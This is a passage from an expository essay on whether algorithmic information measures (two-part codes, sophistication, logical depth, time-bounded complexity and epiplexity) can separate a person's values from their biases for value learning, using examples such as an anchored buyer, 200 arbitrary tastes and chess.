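Philosophers have revised Dennett's view in opposite directions. James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted a stricter criterion that would admit fewer real patterns and not depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) explains that, under their criterion, a real pattern must support predictions about cases not yet observed, and no other real pattern of lower logical depth (roughly, one that takes less computation to generate) may make it redundant. McAllister objects that this leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to think the world is like that.

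McAllister concludes that all patterns are equally real. We can write any data set as any pattern we like plus a remainder, and scientists routinely use several such splits at once. In measurements of sea level, one pattern is the bulge caused by the Earth's rotation, a rise of about 20 kilometres from pole to equator. Another is the hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, which put the sea around Iceland some 150 metres above the sea around Sri Lanka. The level also differs by about 0.2 metres between the ends of the Panama Canal. These smaller variations are noise to someone studying the bulge but not to someone studying currents.

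Most of the splits that McAllister allows are very poor codes. If we subtract an arbitrary pattern from the data, the remainder is usually as irregular as the data were, and we have to describe the pattern as well. Total length therefore ranks the splits, though not always finely. McAllister accepts that some patterns compress the data better, but denies that this tells us which ones correspond to causes. If the same cause operates among different disturbances, another pattern may compress the data better. The buyer who hears only the digits 00 to 09 supports this objection, since the anchoring is still there even though describing it no longer shortens the total code.

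These philosophers disagree about where pattern ends and noise begins, but however they settle that, the main difficulty for the question of values remains. The buyer's $25 and the pull towards s are both part of the pattern, and both may be real.

Economists face that difficulty when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Some try to remove the errors from people's choices and treat what remains as their true preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues that this practice presupposes a rational agent inside each of us, and that it is fundamentally mistaken to blame errors of reasoning when choices vary with context. On that view, there may be nothing in the buyer that corresponds to a real valuation of $25 or a mistaken pull.

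Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, are more hopeful, and base their approach on Dennett's. But they hold that economists must build a principled account of errant choice into the models they estimate. Because that account comes before any estimation, it is a normative assumption that compression cannot supply.

### How much of human choice is predictable

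Some researchers have measured how much of human choice belongs on the pattern side. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a theory's completeness as

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

A theory scores 0 percent if it predicts no better than a naive rule, and 100 percent if nothing could predict better from the same information. The lowest achievable error is estimated by averaging the responses to each question in one part of the data and testing how well those averages predict the responses in another part. This works when there are many responses to each question.

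If we measure completeness for the anchored buyer against the naive rule "always $25", the constant prediction of $31.13 scores 42 percent and the rule $18.75 + s/4 scores 100 percent. The second rule scores 100 percent whether we say that the buyer anchors or that the buyer likes high digits.

The first set of real data came from 179 students in Zurich, who gave 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries. The naive rule, which predicted that people value a lottery at its average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities but may value extra money less as they get more of it, reduced the error to 99.67. Prospect theory, which also allows people to distort the probabilities, reduced it to 67.38, and the table's error was 65.58. Expected utility theory was therefore 11 percent complete, meaning that it achieved 11 percent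 of the table's improvement on the naive rule, and prospect theory was 95 percent complete.

So a formula with four parameters captures almost everything that the lottery predicts about the average response. With the fitted parameters, a 95 percent chance gets a weight of only about 0.70, and a 5 percent chance gets about 0.10. If these weights are mistakes about probability, a machine acting for the students should ignore them, but if they express a liking for certainty and for long shots, it should respect them. Prospect theory is 95 percent complete under either interpretation, so its completeness doesn't show which one is right.

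About 63 percent of the naive error would remain under even the best rule that uses only the lottery, but not all of this remainder is random. Much of it may arise because different students value the same lottery differently. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest grouping people by their other answers to predict more of it. Noise here means whatever the chosen information does not predict, so it can include one student's stable preference, which someone observing only that student would call a pattern.

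Completeness also varies with the task. A model in which players reason a limited number of steps ahead was 68 percent complete for people's first moves in one set of unfamiliar games and 97 percent complete in another, where one move had a large advantage. The best model of people's attempts to write down random coin tosses was only 24 percent complete, so these sequences contain regularities that existing theories miss. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several later papers also found economic models to be nearly complete on their data.

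A high completeness score may only mean that a theory is flexible enough to fit anything. Fudenberg and colleagues raised this worry about prospect theory but left it open. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, addresses it by scoring theories before fitting them to the data, with parameters drawn from the range that earlier studies support. On valuations of lotteries over gains, from the same experiment in Zurich, prospect theory keeps 66 percent of its fitted completeness, so most of its success comes from prediction rather than flexibility. Expected utility keeps 85 percent of a much lower score, and a third theory, based on disappointment, keeps 3 percent of its own.

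Penalising flexibility can even help to identify which part of a theory explains a regularity in choices. Cueva simulated choices from two theories with two parameters each. In expected utility theory, caution about risk comes from the value of money, while in the rival dual theory it comes from the weighting of probabilities. When expected utility had produced the data, the usual criteria, which count parameters, selected it only 48 percent of the time, because the more flexible dual theory could imitate it. Description length selected it 99 percent of the time. This is useful, but it depends on the two theories predicting different choices, and it cannot show whether a person who weights probabilities oddly is making a mistake.

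Researchers have extended this work with larger records. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in *Science* what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, with roughly 10,000 choice problems, and used it to train neural networks that predicted people's decisions better than the established theories. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature*, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. Critics have questioned whether such a model explains the mind or only imitates its output. Even perfect imitation would not solve Christiano's problem of identifying the mistakes, because nothing in the training marks whether a choice expresses a bias or a taste.

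None of these measures distinguishes value from error in predictable behaviour. Researchers supply those labels. Fudenberg and colleagues put the lottery task under the heading "Risk Preferences" and describe the coin-toss task as predicting people's errors. They have a good reason to call these errors, because they had asked people to imitate a fair coin and paid them only if their sequences passed as random. A person who avoids long runs of heads is failing at what they were trying to do. The students in Zurich had no such target, since nobody had told them what a lottery should be worth to them.

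## Sophistication and why it discards arbitrary tastes

Splitting a record into structure and noise puts both the anchored buyer's value and their bias in the structure, because both follow rules. The split could still help an observer learn values if it reliably counted what a person wants as structure. But the standard measure of structure is sophistication, the complexity of the simplest sufficient statistic, and it often counts what a person wants as noise.

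### Programs as models

Moshe Koppel introduced the term in the late 1980s and developed the idea with Henri Atlan. Their models are programs instead of sets. A program Q reads some data d and prints the record x, so Q and d together make a two-part code, with the regularities in Q and everything else in d. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, define the sophistication of a finite string x as

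soph_c(x) = the smallest |Q| such that Q(d) = x for some d, with |Q| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c,

where Q must halt on every input. The number c, called the slack, is how many bits longer than the shortest description the code may be.

A thousand coin tosses have almost no sophistication, because a program that just copies its input will print them when given them as data. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes the original explanation that the structure of a random string is empty. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi considers a string that repeats the same two digits 13 times. The program contains the repeating pattern and the data is the number 13, so even the number of repetitions is not part of the structure.

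The definition works only if Q must halt on every input. Otherwise, we could use a universal machine U, which can run any program on any data, as the model for every string and supply the string's shortest program as the data. This code is |U| + K(x) bits long, and |U| is the same for every x, so no string would have sophistication above |U| bits. Vitányi excludes U by allowing only *total* programs, which halt on every input. U is not total, because some of the programs it can run never halt.

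If Q is total, we can run it on every input of the same length as d and list the outputs. The list is a finite set that contains x, which is the kind of model Kolmogorov used. Vitányi proves that finite sets, computable probability distributions and total programs all assign a string the same amount of structure, up to a logarithmic error. Some strings are almost entirely structure. For each length n, there is a string with a sophistication of at least n − log n − 2 log log n, up to a constant. For 1,000 digits, this bound is about 983 bits, ignoring the constant.

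### The sophisticated core

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI agents, is interested in the program Q itself as well as its length. Kosoy calls the shortest such program the *sophisticated core* of x. It is what remains of the description after we remove the hard-coded data.

Kosoy proposed the idea for a problem in reinforcement learning, not for learning values. Suppose an agent starts with a simplicity prior over environments, and we measure its regret against a rival that already knows the true environment. The environment might be a building with 1,000 doors, each of which opens either by pushing or by pulling, in no discernible pattern. The prior contains a hypothesis for each of the 2^1000 arrangements. Each hypothesis consists of a template P and 1,000 hard-coded bits, so its weight is about 2^−(|P| + 1000), and all of them together weigh about 2^−|P|. Because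 P is short, the prior gives such buildings substantial weight. The agent will get about 500 doors wrong at the first attempt and the rival none, so any regret guarantee that covers cases like this has to be weak.

Kosoy's remedy is to group the hypotheses that share a core and compare the learner with a rival that knows only the group. This rival knows how the doors work but not which way each one opens, so it also gets about 500 wrong. Discarding the hard-coded bits makes sense here because no newcomer could have known them. But when the record describes a person, those bits may be the ones we want to learn.

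### Two hundred tastes

Suppose a person has 200 arbitrary yes-or-no tastes, such as liking olives or disliking jazz, and none of them helps predict the others. An observer goes through the list 50 times and gets the same answers every time. The resulting 10,000-digit record is a block of 200 digits repeated 50 times. The bits for the first two models in the table are round figures, as before.

| Model | Bits to state the model | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
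|---|---|---|---|
| All records of 10,000 answers | 20 | 10,000 | 10,020 |
| All records in which no taste ever changes | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| The same, with this person's first 100 tastes | 140 | 100 | 240 |
| This record alone | 240 | 0 | 240 |

The last three models are all sufficient. The simplest is the set of all records in which no taste changes, which has 2^200 members, one for each possible combination of tastes. The sophistication of the record is therefore 40 bits, and the 200 bits that specify what the person likes are in the second part of the code, where the theory puts noise. The 40 bits describe a program that repeats any given block of 200 digits 50 times, and this program is the same for everyone with stable tastes, including someone with the opposite taste on every item.

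Asking more often does not help. After 5,000 rounds the observer could hardly doubt that the person likes olives, but recording the larger number of rounds adds only a few bits to the model, and the block is as arbitrary as before. On the structure function, the tastes lie along the diagonal, where each taste we add makes the model one bit longer and the rest of the code one bit shorter. Models with none, half or all of the tastes therefore give equally short codes, and choosing the simplest model removes every taste.

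People also make slips. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, recording the slips takes 0.47 bits per answer, or about 4,690 bits in total. Adding 200 bits for the tastes and 50 bits for a model that includes the error rate brings the whole record to 4,940 bits. The second part of the code now contains 4,890 bits, which cover both tastes and slips, and the split between model and data does not distinguish one from the other.

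The same happens to any arbitrary number in a model. Suppose we have a family of distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ that takes b bits to write down. Let M be the average of the whole family. For the right value of θ, M(x) is at least 2^−b P_θ(x), so

−log M(x) ≤ b − log P_θ(x).

Using M makes the second part of the code at most b bits longer. But describing M doesn't require specifying θ, so if the bits of θ are arbitrary, the first part becomes b bits shorter. If P_θ was a sufficient statistic, M is one too, and it is simpler.

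For the anchored buyer, we allowed 60 bits for a formula with three numbers, which was a sufficient model but not the simplest one. If 30 of those bits specify the numbers, there is a sufficient 30-bit model in which the price is some amount, plus some fraction of s, plus some normal scatter. The value of $25 and the pull of one quarter both move into the second part. So sophistication again treats the value and the bias alike, this time by discarding both. It keeps the general form of the rule, which would interest a psychologist but is little use to someone shopping for this buyer.

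### Comparing two records of the same person

Unlike slips, tastes last. A natural repair is to take two records of the same person and keep what they have in common. The algorithmic mutual information between records x and y is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

the number of bits we save by describing the two together. Suppose y comes from another 50 rounds with the same person, with new slips. Each record takes 4,940 bits on its own. Together they need the model once, the tastes once and both sets of slips, which comes to 50 + 200 + 9,380 = 9,630 bits. The records therefore share 9,880 − 9,630 = 250 bits. If y came from a stranger with unrelated tastes, we would have to describe 400 tastes, and the records would share only the 50 bits of the model. The difference is the 200 bits that sophistication discarded.

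In this example we can also find those bits by taking the most common answer to each question. The chance that slips make up half or more of the 50 answers about olives is around one in a trillion. In general, mutual information is harder to use because no program can compute it. A compression program does not give a bound either, because it can overestimate each of the three complexities by a different amount.

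Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) give an example in *Two problems for sophistication* that helps explain why a second record is useful. We could describe a digital copy of a Monet painting as an image, a painting, a Monet or that particular Monet. Intuitively, they write, choosing among these descriptions requires further assumptions or a second sample from the same source. With people, the choice of second sample determines the level of description. Another record of the same person picks out what is personal, and a record of a stranger picks out what the two people have in common.

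But the comparison preserves lasting biases as well as lasting tastes. Suppose 20 of the 200 answers are habits the person regrets, such as accepting a cigarette after dinner. These answers recur as reliably as the other 180, so the records still share 250 bits. Two records of the anchored buyer share the $25, the pull towards the digits and the size of the scatter. Mutual information depends only on the records, so it is the same for every compatible planner-reward pair and cannot show which lasting features are values.

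It can also miss values that are new. If the person becomes a vegetarian between the two records, the records share the old smoking habit but not the new conviction. We could try to remove biases by varying the conditions, for instance by asking about food before and after a meal and treating any answer that changes as a mistake. This assumes that hunger distorts what people want from food, but hunger may be part of what makes food worth having. The assumption may be reasonable in a particular case, but it is normative.

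Vitányi's version of the theory makes choices of this kind explicit through a distortion function, which measures how far a model falls short of representing the data. In compressed audio, for example, losing frequencies that nobody can hear adds little distortion. Vitányi notes that choosing this function means selecting which aspects of the data are meaningful. To choose one that penalises the loss of tastes but not of regretted habits, an observer would first have to know which answers reflected tastes and which reflected habits.

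### The slack and the programming language

There are also technical doubts about whether sophistication is a property of the record. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many strings, raising a large slack c by a multiple of log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. They conclude that sophistication is a function of the slack, much like the structure function, rather than a single number. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow had earlier proposed *coarse sophistication*, which penalises slack by taking the smallest value of soph_c(x) + c. *m-sophistication* (2010) introduces a measure that lies between the two, up to small errors.

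This instability need not be a concern when studying ordinary behaviour, because ordinary random processes almost never produce strings with nearly maximal sophistication. The record of 200 tastes gets the same 40-bit model from the table at any slack below 9,780 bits.

The objections of Bloem and colleagues are harder to avoid because they apply to ordinary strings too. A change of programming language alters the length of each model by a limited amount, but even a small change can push a model outside the slack. Suppose a language adds 100 bits to every model except those that contain a single string, and the slack is 50 bits. Only one model in the table, the record alone, now qualifies, so the sophistication jumps from 40 bits to 240 and all the tastes count as structure, as do any slips the person makes. Bloem and colleagues prove that, when the models are finite sets, such a language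 exists for any fixed slack. They consider letting the slack depend on the language, but see no obvious way to choose the slack.

Some early definitions had a cruder problem because they measured the model's length in whatever encoding the chosen language used. Bloem and colleagues, in their slides *The problem of Sophistication*, describe a valid universal machine that encodes other machines as rows of zeros. A machine that normally takes 400 bits would need more storage than the observable universe contains. Using the model's Kolmogorov complexity instead, as Vitányi does, removes this problem but not the previous one.

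Requiring total programs does not fully solve the problem of universal models either. A machine can run any program we give it but stop after a number of steps set by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the limit makes no difference to any ordinary computation. This machine always halts, so it is an admissible model. Bloem and colleagues prove that, in some languages, this one machine limits the sophistication of every string that has a short enough program running within the time limit. In their example, data come from an elaborate random process with the collected works of Shakespeare encoded in it, and the Shakespeare counts as noise. In such a language, a person's whole psychology would go into the second part of the code, along with the 200 tastes.

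The problem remains if we ask only that x be a typical member of the model. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) calls the two notions of sophistication "basically equivalent". Bloem and colleagues show that the typical-member version, with finite sets as models and enough slack, gives ordinary strings a sophistication of at most K(K(x)) plus a constant. K(K(x)) is the number of bits needed to state how complex x is, which is only about 40 for a human policy with a complexity of a billion bits.

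*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds that mathematicians have proved that highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can point to a specific one. The paper attributes part of this difficulty to the definition allowing unlimited computing time, and instead considers observers with limited computing power.

Bloem and colleagues suspect that no objective line between structure and noise exists, and one of their arguments applies to tastes. Suppose we create a simulated person by tossing a coin for each of the 200 tastes, then record the person's answers. The record is a sample both from the process that creates such people and from the particular person it created. A model of the process and a model of the person both describe the source correctly, so a rule that accepts only one of them must reject a correct model.

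They would keep the rest of the theory, because comparing code lengths and fit still excludes bad models, such as one that treats the Monet as a recording of jazz. On this view, an observer may keep the tastes in the model, but the code lengths do not require this and would equally allow a model that kept the tastes and half the slips.

### Standard descriptions and strong models

The simplest sufficient statistic can also contain information that has little to do with the person. One example is what Vereshchagin and Shen call *standard descriptions*, the uninformative blocks from the list of all strings of limited complexity. The information in such a block amounts to a count of strings, and anyone who knew that count could work out which short programs halt. If the structure function falls steeply just before it reaches the sufficiency line, every simplest sufficient statistic contains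 this information.

The example of the 200 tastes has only 40 bits of structure, so the logarithmic errors in these theorems are too large for us to learn much about it from them. But if the simplest sufficient statistic of someone's behaviour had a million bits, and the curve fell steeply towards it, those bits would be interchangeable with a million bits about halting programs. Nobody expects human psychology to consist of such information, which is another reason to expect most of its detail to end up in the second part of the code.

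The attempted fix is to require a strong model. A model is strong if a short program that halts on every string can compute it from x. Vereshchagin and Shen explain that this requirement is based on a stricter test of when two objects contain the same information. Under this test, short programs that always halt must be able to compute each object from the other, so even a string and its own shortest program can contain different information.

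A theorem by Alexey Milovanov shows that requiring models to be strong can exclude the unwanted blocks. It covers strings whose first half has no good model simpler than itself and whose second half is random. For such a string, the set of all strings with the same first half is a natural, strong model. If a simple program generates the list, no standard description of similar complexity and size is strong.

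Requiring models to be strong has drawbacks. Some strings, which Vereshchagin and Shen call "strange", have good models but no strong models that are nearly as good, and random sampling from certain sets produces strange strings with high probability. Bloem and colleagues point out that the set containing only x is always a strong model. A language can therefore still make that set the only candidate, in which case all the noise in x counts as structure.

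Requiring a strong model does not change the result for the 200 tastes. A simple program can sort records of 10,000 digits into those that repeat the same block and those that do not, so the set of all repeating records is a strong model. Another simple program can put each repeating record in its own class according to its tastes, so the model that specifies every taste is also strong. Since both models are strong, choosing the simpler one still discards the tastes.

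Vereshchagin and Shen leave several questions open, including whether two simplest strong sufficient statistics of the same string always contain the same information by the stricter test. Another is whether two strong sufficient models with little overlap can always merge into a larger, simpler one. For the record without slips, they can. Suppose one observer's model specifies the first 100 tastes and another's specifies the last 100. Each set has 2^100 members, and only this person's record belongs to both. The merged model is the set of all 2^200 repeating records, which is the size their conjecture requires. It specifies none of the tastes that the two observers' models specified.

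## Logical depth and the cost of computing time

The measures discussed so far count bits and ignore running time, so two programs of the same length count as equally simple even if one finishes in a second and the other would take billions of years. Much of the difference between having a goal and achieving it is computation. For example, a beginner can learn what counts as winning at chess in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to play perfectly. A measure that includes running time might therefore distinguish values from planning in cases where description length does not.

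### Short programs that run for a long time

The physicist Charles Bennett introduced *logical depth* in the 1980s to measure how much computational work it takes to produce an object. Vereshchagin and Shen quote his example of a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from recalculating the daily positions.

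Antunes and colleagues use a simple version of the definition:

depth_c(x) = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and is at most c bits longer than the shortest such program.

The allowance c, called the significance level, keeps the measure stable. A program one bit longer than the shortest might finish a million times sooner, and a small change of programming language could make that program the shortest. Without the allowance, the measured depth would then drop by the same factor.

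| String | Shortest program | Running time | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | Short, because it only copies its data | Low |
| A million ones | A few dozen bits | Short | Low |
| The best moves in a million chess positions | A few thousand bits | Astronomical, as far as anyone knows | High |

In the last row, a simple rule generates the positions, so the program needs only that rule, the rules of chess and an exhaustive search. A much faster program could list the moves, but at about five bits per move it would be five million bits long. Programs that search a few moves ahead and include a list of corrections fall between these two in length and speed, so the depth drops in stages as c grows.

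Bennett preferred a definition based on evidence. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Such a program is a poor explanation because it contains at least s bits of ad hoc assumptions. Coin tosses would produce one with a probability of at most about 2^−s. If s is 20, producing the object in fewer than d steps would require a coincidence of about one in a million.

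This definition implies the *slow-growth law*, that a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. Suppose a fast routine of f bits turns y into x, and y has a quick program that is compressible by fewer than s bits. Joining the two gives a quick program for x. Apart from a constant, this joined program is compressible by fewer than s + f bits, because otherwise we could compress the program for y by s bits or more. If the routine is short, x is therefore hardly deeper than y. A fast randomized process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, but only with low probability.

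Bennett illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrient. Adding one bacterium hardly changes the flask's energy but greatly increases its depth, because the bacterium carries evidence of a long evolution. Its billions of descendants add little further depth, since copying is quick. Doty and Moser prove slow-growth laws for two more restricted kinds of depth, one based on finite-state machines and the other on polynomial running time. Trivial and random infinite sequences are shallow under either definition.

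Like Kolmogorov complexity, depth is not computable. According to Bennett, we can prove with exponential effort that a deep object is deep, but we cannot prove that a shallow object is shallow.

### How depth is related to sophistication

Kolmogorov acknowledged in his first paper on complexity that his definition ignored the effort of running a program. He planned another paper about objects whose short programs all take unrealistically long to run, but never published it. Vereshchagin and Shen regard algorithmic statistics as one way of carrying out that plan, because depth and the quality of simple models follow the same curve.

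Let B(i) be the largest number with a complexity of at most i bits, which is also, up to a small change in i, the longest that any program of i bits can run before halting. For each i, we find the shortest program that prints x within B(i) steps and count how many bits longer it is than K(x). Vereshchagin and Shen show that this excess equals the smallest randomness deficiency of x in any model of about i bits, up to logarithmic errors.

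For one direction of the proof, suppose a program of i bits lists a set of 2^j strings that includes x. That program halts within about B(i) steps, and another j bits pick x out of the list, so x has a program of about i + j bits that runs in about B(i) steps. For the other direction, we collect all the strings that have programs of a given length running within B(i) steps. We cannot compute B(i), but we can keep an estimate that rises toward it, changing at most about 2^i times. Each change adds a batch of strings, and the batch containing x is a model that takes about i bits to name.

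Antunes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sophistication, which agrees with depth up to logarithmic changes in both the value and the slack once depth is converted from steps to bits on this scale. Koppel had already proved a similar equivalence for infinite sequences. Since one definition is based on program size and the other on time, Koppel hoped the proof would show that the concept is natural.

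But B grows faster than any computable function, so every practical running time falls at the bottom of the scale. A search of 10^120 steps is far too long to run, yet the number 10^120 takes only a few dozen bits to describe. The list of best chess moves therefore has almost no sophistication, though printing it from a short description would take impractically long. The equivalence holds only for times far beyond any real computation, and at ordinary running times depth can still capture differences that sophistication misses.

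### A simple goal and a long search

Bennett distinguishes deep objects from *ambitious* ones, which start a long computation when run but contain no evidence that anyone has carried it out. A program that contains the rules of chess and computes the best move is ambitious, while a record of perfect play is deep. This suggests a way to divide behaviour into a reward and a planner. The reward would be short and quick to evaluate, such as 1 for checkmate and 0 for anything else. The planner would contain the long computation that turns the reward into good moves.

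For a perfect chess player, the rule gives a principled reason to reject the greedy pair. That pair rewards the player for making whichever move the policy prescribes, so evaluating the reward requires the whole search. The indifferent pair is harder to exclude, because no reward is quicker to evaluate than zero. To exclude it, we would also have to require that knowing the reward makes the policy easier to describe, which a reward of zero does not do. Measures of goal-directed intelligence use similar conditions.

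The pair with both signs reversed passes all these tests. A reward of −1 for checkmate is as quick to evaluate as the original reward and gives the same information about the policy. The reversed planner searches for the moves that do worst by this reward, which takes exactly as long as searching for the best moves under the original.

The rule works less well for ordinary people. The buyer who anchors on two digits, s, names a price of about $18.75 + s/4. This policy is logically shallow, since it takes only one division and one addition. A reward that includes the pull towards s takes only a step or two longer to evaluate than one that leaves it out, so running time gives us no reason to move the pull into the planner.

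Many biases are shortcuts like this one that spare people the effort of a better decision, but others have a long history. A chess master can find a strong move in seconds because of years of practice. During those years, the master may also have learned to play too cautiously against stronger opponents. A short program that reproduced either the skill or the excessive caution might have to repeat much of that learning. Great depth is therefore evidence of a long history, but not of whether that history produced a skill or a mistake.

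Values also vary in depth. The 200 arbitrary tastes in the earlier example are shallow, because a quick program can copy the block of answers 50 times. A person's idea of justice may result from decades of thought, and it may also be slow to apply, since judging whether a tax is fair can require working out its effects on millions of people. A rule that allowed only quick evaluations into the reward would assign that part of the person's values to the planner.

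Evolution poses a further problem. Bennett considers even a single DNA molecule deep, because it contains evidence of the history that produced it. If we look for a short goal that leads to human behaviour after a very long computation, leaving descendants is an obvious candidate. But most people do not value having descendants above everything else, and someone who chooses to have no children is not necessarily making a mistake.

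Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar objection to theories that treat biases as efficient uses of limited computation. Such theories might explain many biases as the best a mind could do in the environments where it evolved, and so provide prior probabilities for planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think working this out would be extremely difficult and would also require assuming that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

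### Charging for time

We could also add the running time to the length of an explanation and then look for the smallest total. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix, because the greedy pair seems to waste so much time that the total might exclude it. They define two measures:

Kt(p, R) = length of the programs for p and R + log t

KT(p, R) = length of the programs for p and R + t

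Here t is the number of steps needed to run the planner on the reward, and we choose the programs that minimise the total. Doubling the running time adds one bit under Kt, while every step adds one bit under KT.

Vereshchagin and Shen justify the logarithm by explaining that a universal machine can simulate other machines with only a constant factor of delay, which the logarithm turns into a constant number of bits. If we give each pair a weight of 2^−Kt, we get a form of the *speed prior* proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Unlike the simplicity prior, it also halves a hypothesis's weight each time the running time doubles.

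Neither measure excludes the indifferent pair. Its planner doesn't use the reward, so running it takes about as long as running the policy, and the zero reward adds almost nothing to the length. Every compatible pair has to compute the policy, so no pair can score much better on either measure.

We can treat the programs for the intended planner and reward as a single program for the policy, and call the whole thing a planner that ignores its input. The computer carries out almost the same steps as before, so it takes almost the same time. We have only changed which part of the program we call the reward. The same argument applies to memory, energy or any other resource that depends on the computation and not on our names for its parts.

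The greedy pair is slower. Its planner computes the reward for each available action, and the reward function runs the whole policy each time to check whether the action is the prescribed one. With ten actions, the policy runs ten times. Under Kt this adds log 10, or about 3.3 bits, which makes the pair ten times less probable. With a thousand actions, the penalty is still only about 10 bits. Under KT the penalty is far larger. If the policy takes 1,000 steps to choose an action, the greedy pair takes about 10,000, and the extra 9,000 steps add 9,000 bits.

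Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this penalty with two wrappers. The first wraps the policy's program, turning it into the greedy pair's reward function. The second wraps the greedy planner and inspects the source code of the reward function it receives. If the code has the form of a wrapped policy, the second wrapper extracts the policy, runs it once and performs the resulting action. Otherwise, it runs the ordinary greedy planner.

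The wrapped planner always chooses the same action as the greedy planner, so it is still greedy as a function. But on the wrapped reward it takes little longer to run than the policy alone, and both wrappers are short. The greedy pair and its negated version are therefore again close to the minimum under both Kt and KT.

The trick works only if a planner may read the reward's source code. One could reasonably forbid this and let the planner only query the reward of one action at a time. KT then penalises the greedy pair heavily, but this helps little, because the planner in the indifferent pair never queries the reward, so that pair's KT stays as low as before.

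The reversed version of the intended pair is hardly any slower than the original, because we can write the reward with its signs flipped from the start and have the planner minimise it instead of maximising it. If we instead inserted a sign change each time the planner evaluates the reward, a planner that does so a million times would need at least a million extra steps, which KT would count as a million bits.

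How heavily we penalise computing time does affect which explanation of a skilled agent is best. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules alone after thousands of hours on specialised processors. Its trained network takes up megabytes. Suppose the rules and the training method take a million bits to describe and 10^21 steps to run, while the finished network takes 80 million bits to describe and a billion steps to run per move.

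| Explanation of the moves | Length in bits | Steps | Kt | KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, goal and training method | 1 million | 10^21 | About 1 million | About 10^21 |
| Finished network | 80 million | 10^9 | About 80 million | About 1.1 billion |

Kt is lower for the explanation that states the goal of the game, because 10^21 steps add only 70 bits. KT is lower for the finished network, which need not state any goal separately. So a small penalty on computing time can bring a goal back into the best description of an expert's behaviour. But that description is one program for the whole policy, and Kt does not require us to call the winning condition a reward. For a person, the corresponding short but slow explanation might be a simulation of evolution.

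### Observers with limited computing power

Instead of charging for time, we can limit how much of it an observer has. The paper on AlphaZero's example defines *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It considers only programs P that can sample data and calculate probabilities within a time limit T. Among these, it chooses the program P* that minimises

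|P| + the average of log 1/P(X),

where X is the data and the average covers the different forms the data might take. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X. The average number of bits needed to encode the data with P* is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how random the data look to this observer. This is again a two-part code, but its models have to run in a realistic time.

The limit matters most for data from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. Suppose a person answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions by running such a generator in their head from a seed of 128 bits. An observer with unlimited time can describe the answers by giving the generator and its seed, but an observer limited to polynomial time needs about 10,000 bits. The paper proves that, for the limited observer, such strings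 have nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. What counts as noise in a person's behaviour therefore depends on the observer's computing power.

Researchers can estimate epiplexity by training a neural network. For a rough estimate, they plot the network's prediction error during training and measure the area between that curve and its final level. If the error falls steadily for a long time, the network has learned a lot of structure. For a more rigorous estimate, they train a student network on data generated by a teacher network and add up the differences between their predictions. This method is two to ten times slower.

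One set of experiments used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule about each cell and its neighbours. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produced simple patterns with little epiplexity or entropy. Rule 30 produced output that the networks could not distinguish from random, with high entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 produced a mixture of patterns and apparent randomness, and the networks kept learning from it as training continued. The three rules are almost equally short, so a measure that ignores computing time would hardly distinguish them.

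Another experiment trained networks on records of online chess games. Some were given the moves followed by the final board, while others were given the final board first and had to predict the moves from it. The (board-first) data was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first networks were about as good at chess puzzles as the others, and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

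A time limit can also make some of the personal detail that sophistication discards count as structure. Sophistication leaves out the numbers in a model because averaging over every value they might take gives a simpler model. If the numbers take up 30 bits and there is no shortcut, that average requires about a billion calculations, and with 100 bits it is infeasible. A bounded observer then has to keep the numbers in the program, where they count as structure whether they describe values or biases. The 200 tastes still end up in the entropy, because they are independent and the observer can average over the two possible answers to each question separately.

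Observers with limited computing power may also have a reason to think in terms of goals. In a further experiment with rule 54, networks with too little computing power to simulate every step appeared to learn rules about larger patterns that move and collide, and their epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, a network that simulated each step did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. People, who cannot simulate one another's brains, might similarly describe each other through wants and beliefs. If so, a planner-reward pair could be part of the best description available to a human observer, though a much more powerful observer might not need one.

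This does not identify the right pair, because epiplexity depends only on the behaviour and the time limit, so it is the same for all compatible pairs. The paper also discusses an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, of a model reading a murder mystery. To predict the name when the text reveals the culprit, the model has to work out who did it. Hidden facts of this kind eventually affect the data, so a better predictor has to infer them. A record of purchases is different because it never reveals which ones were mistakes.

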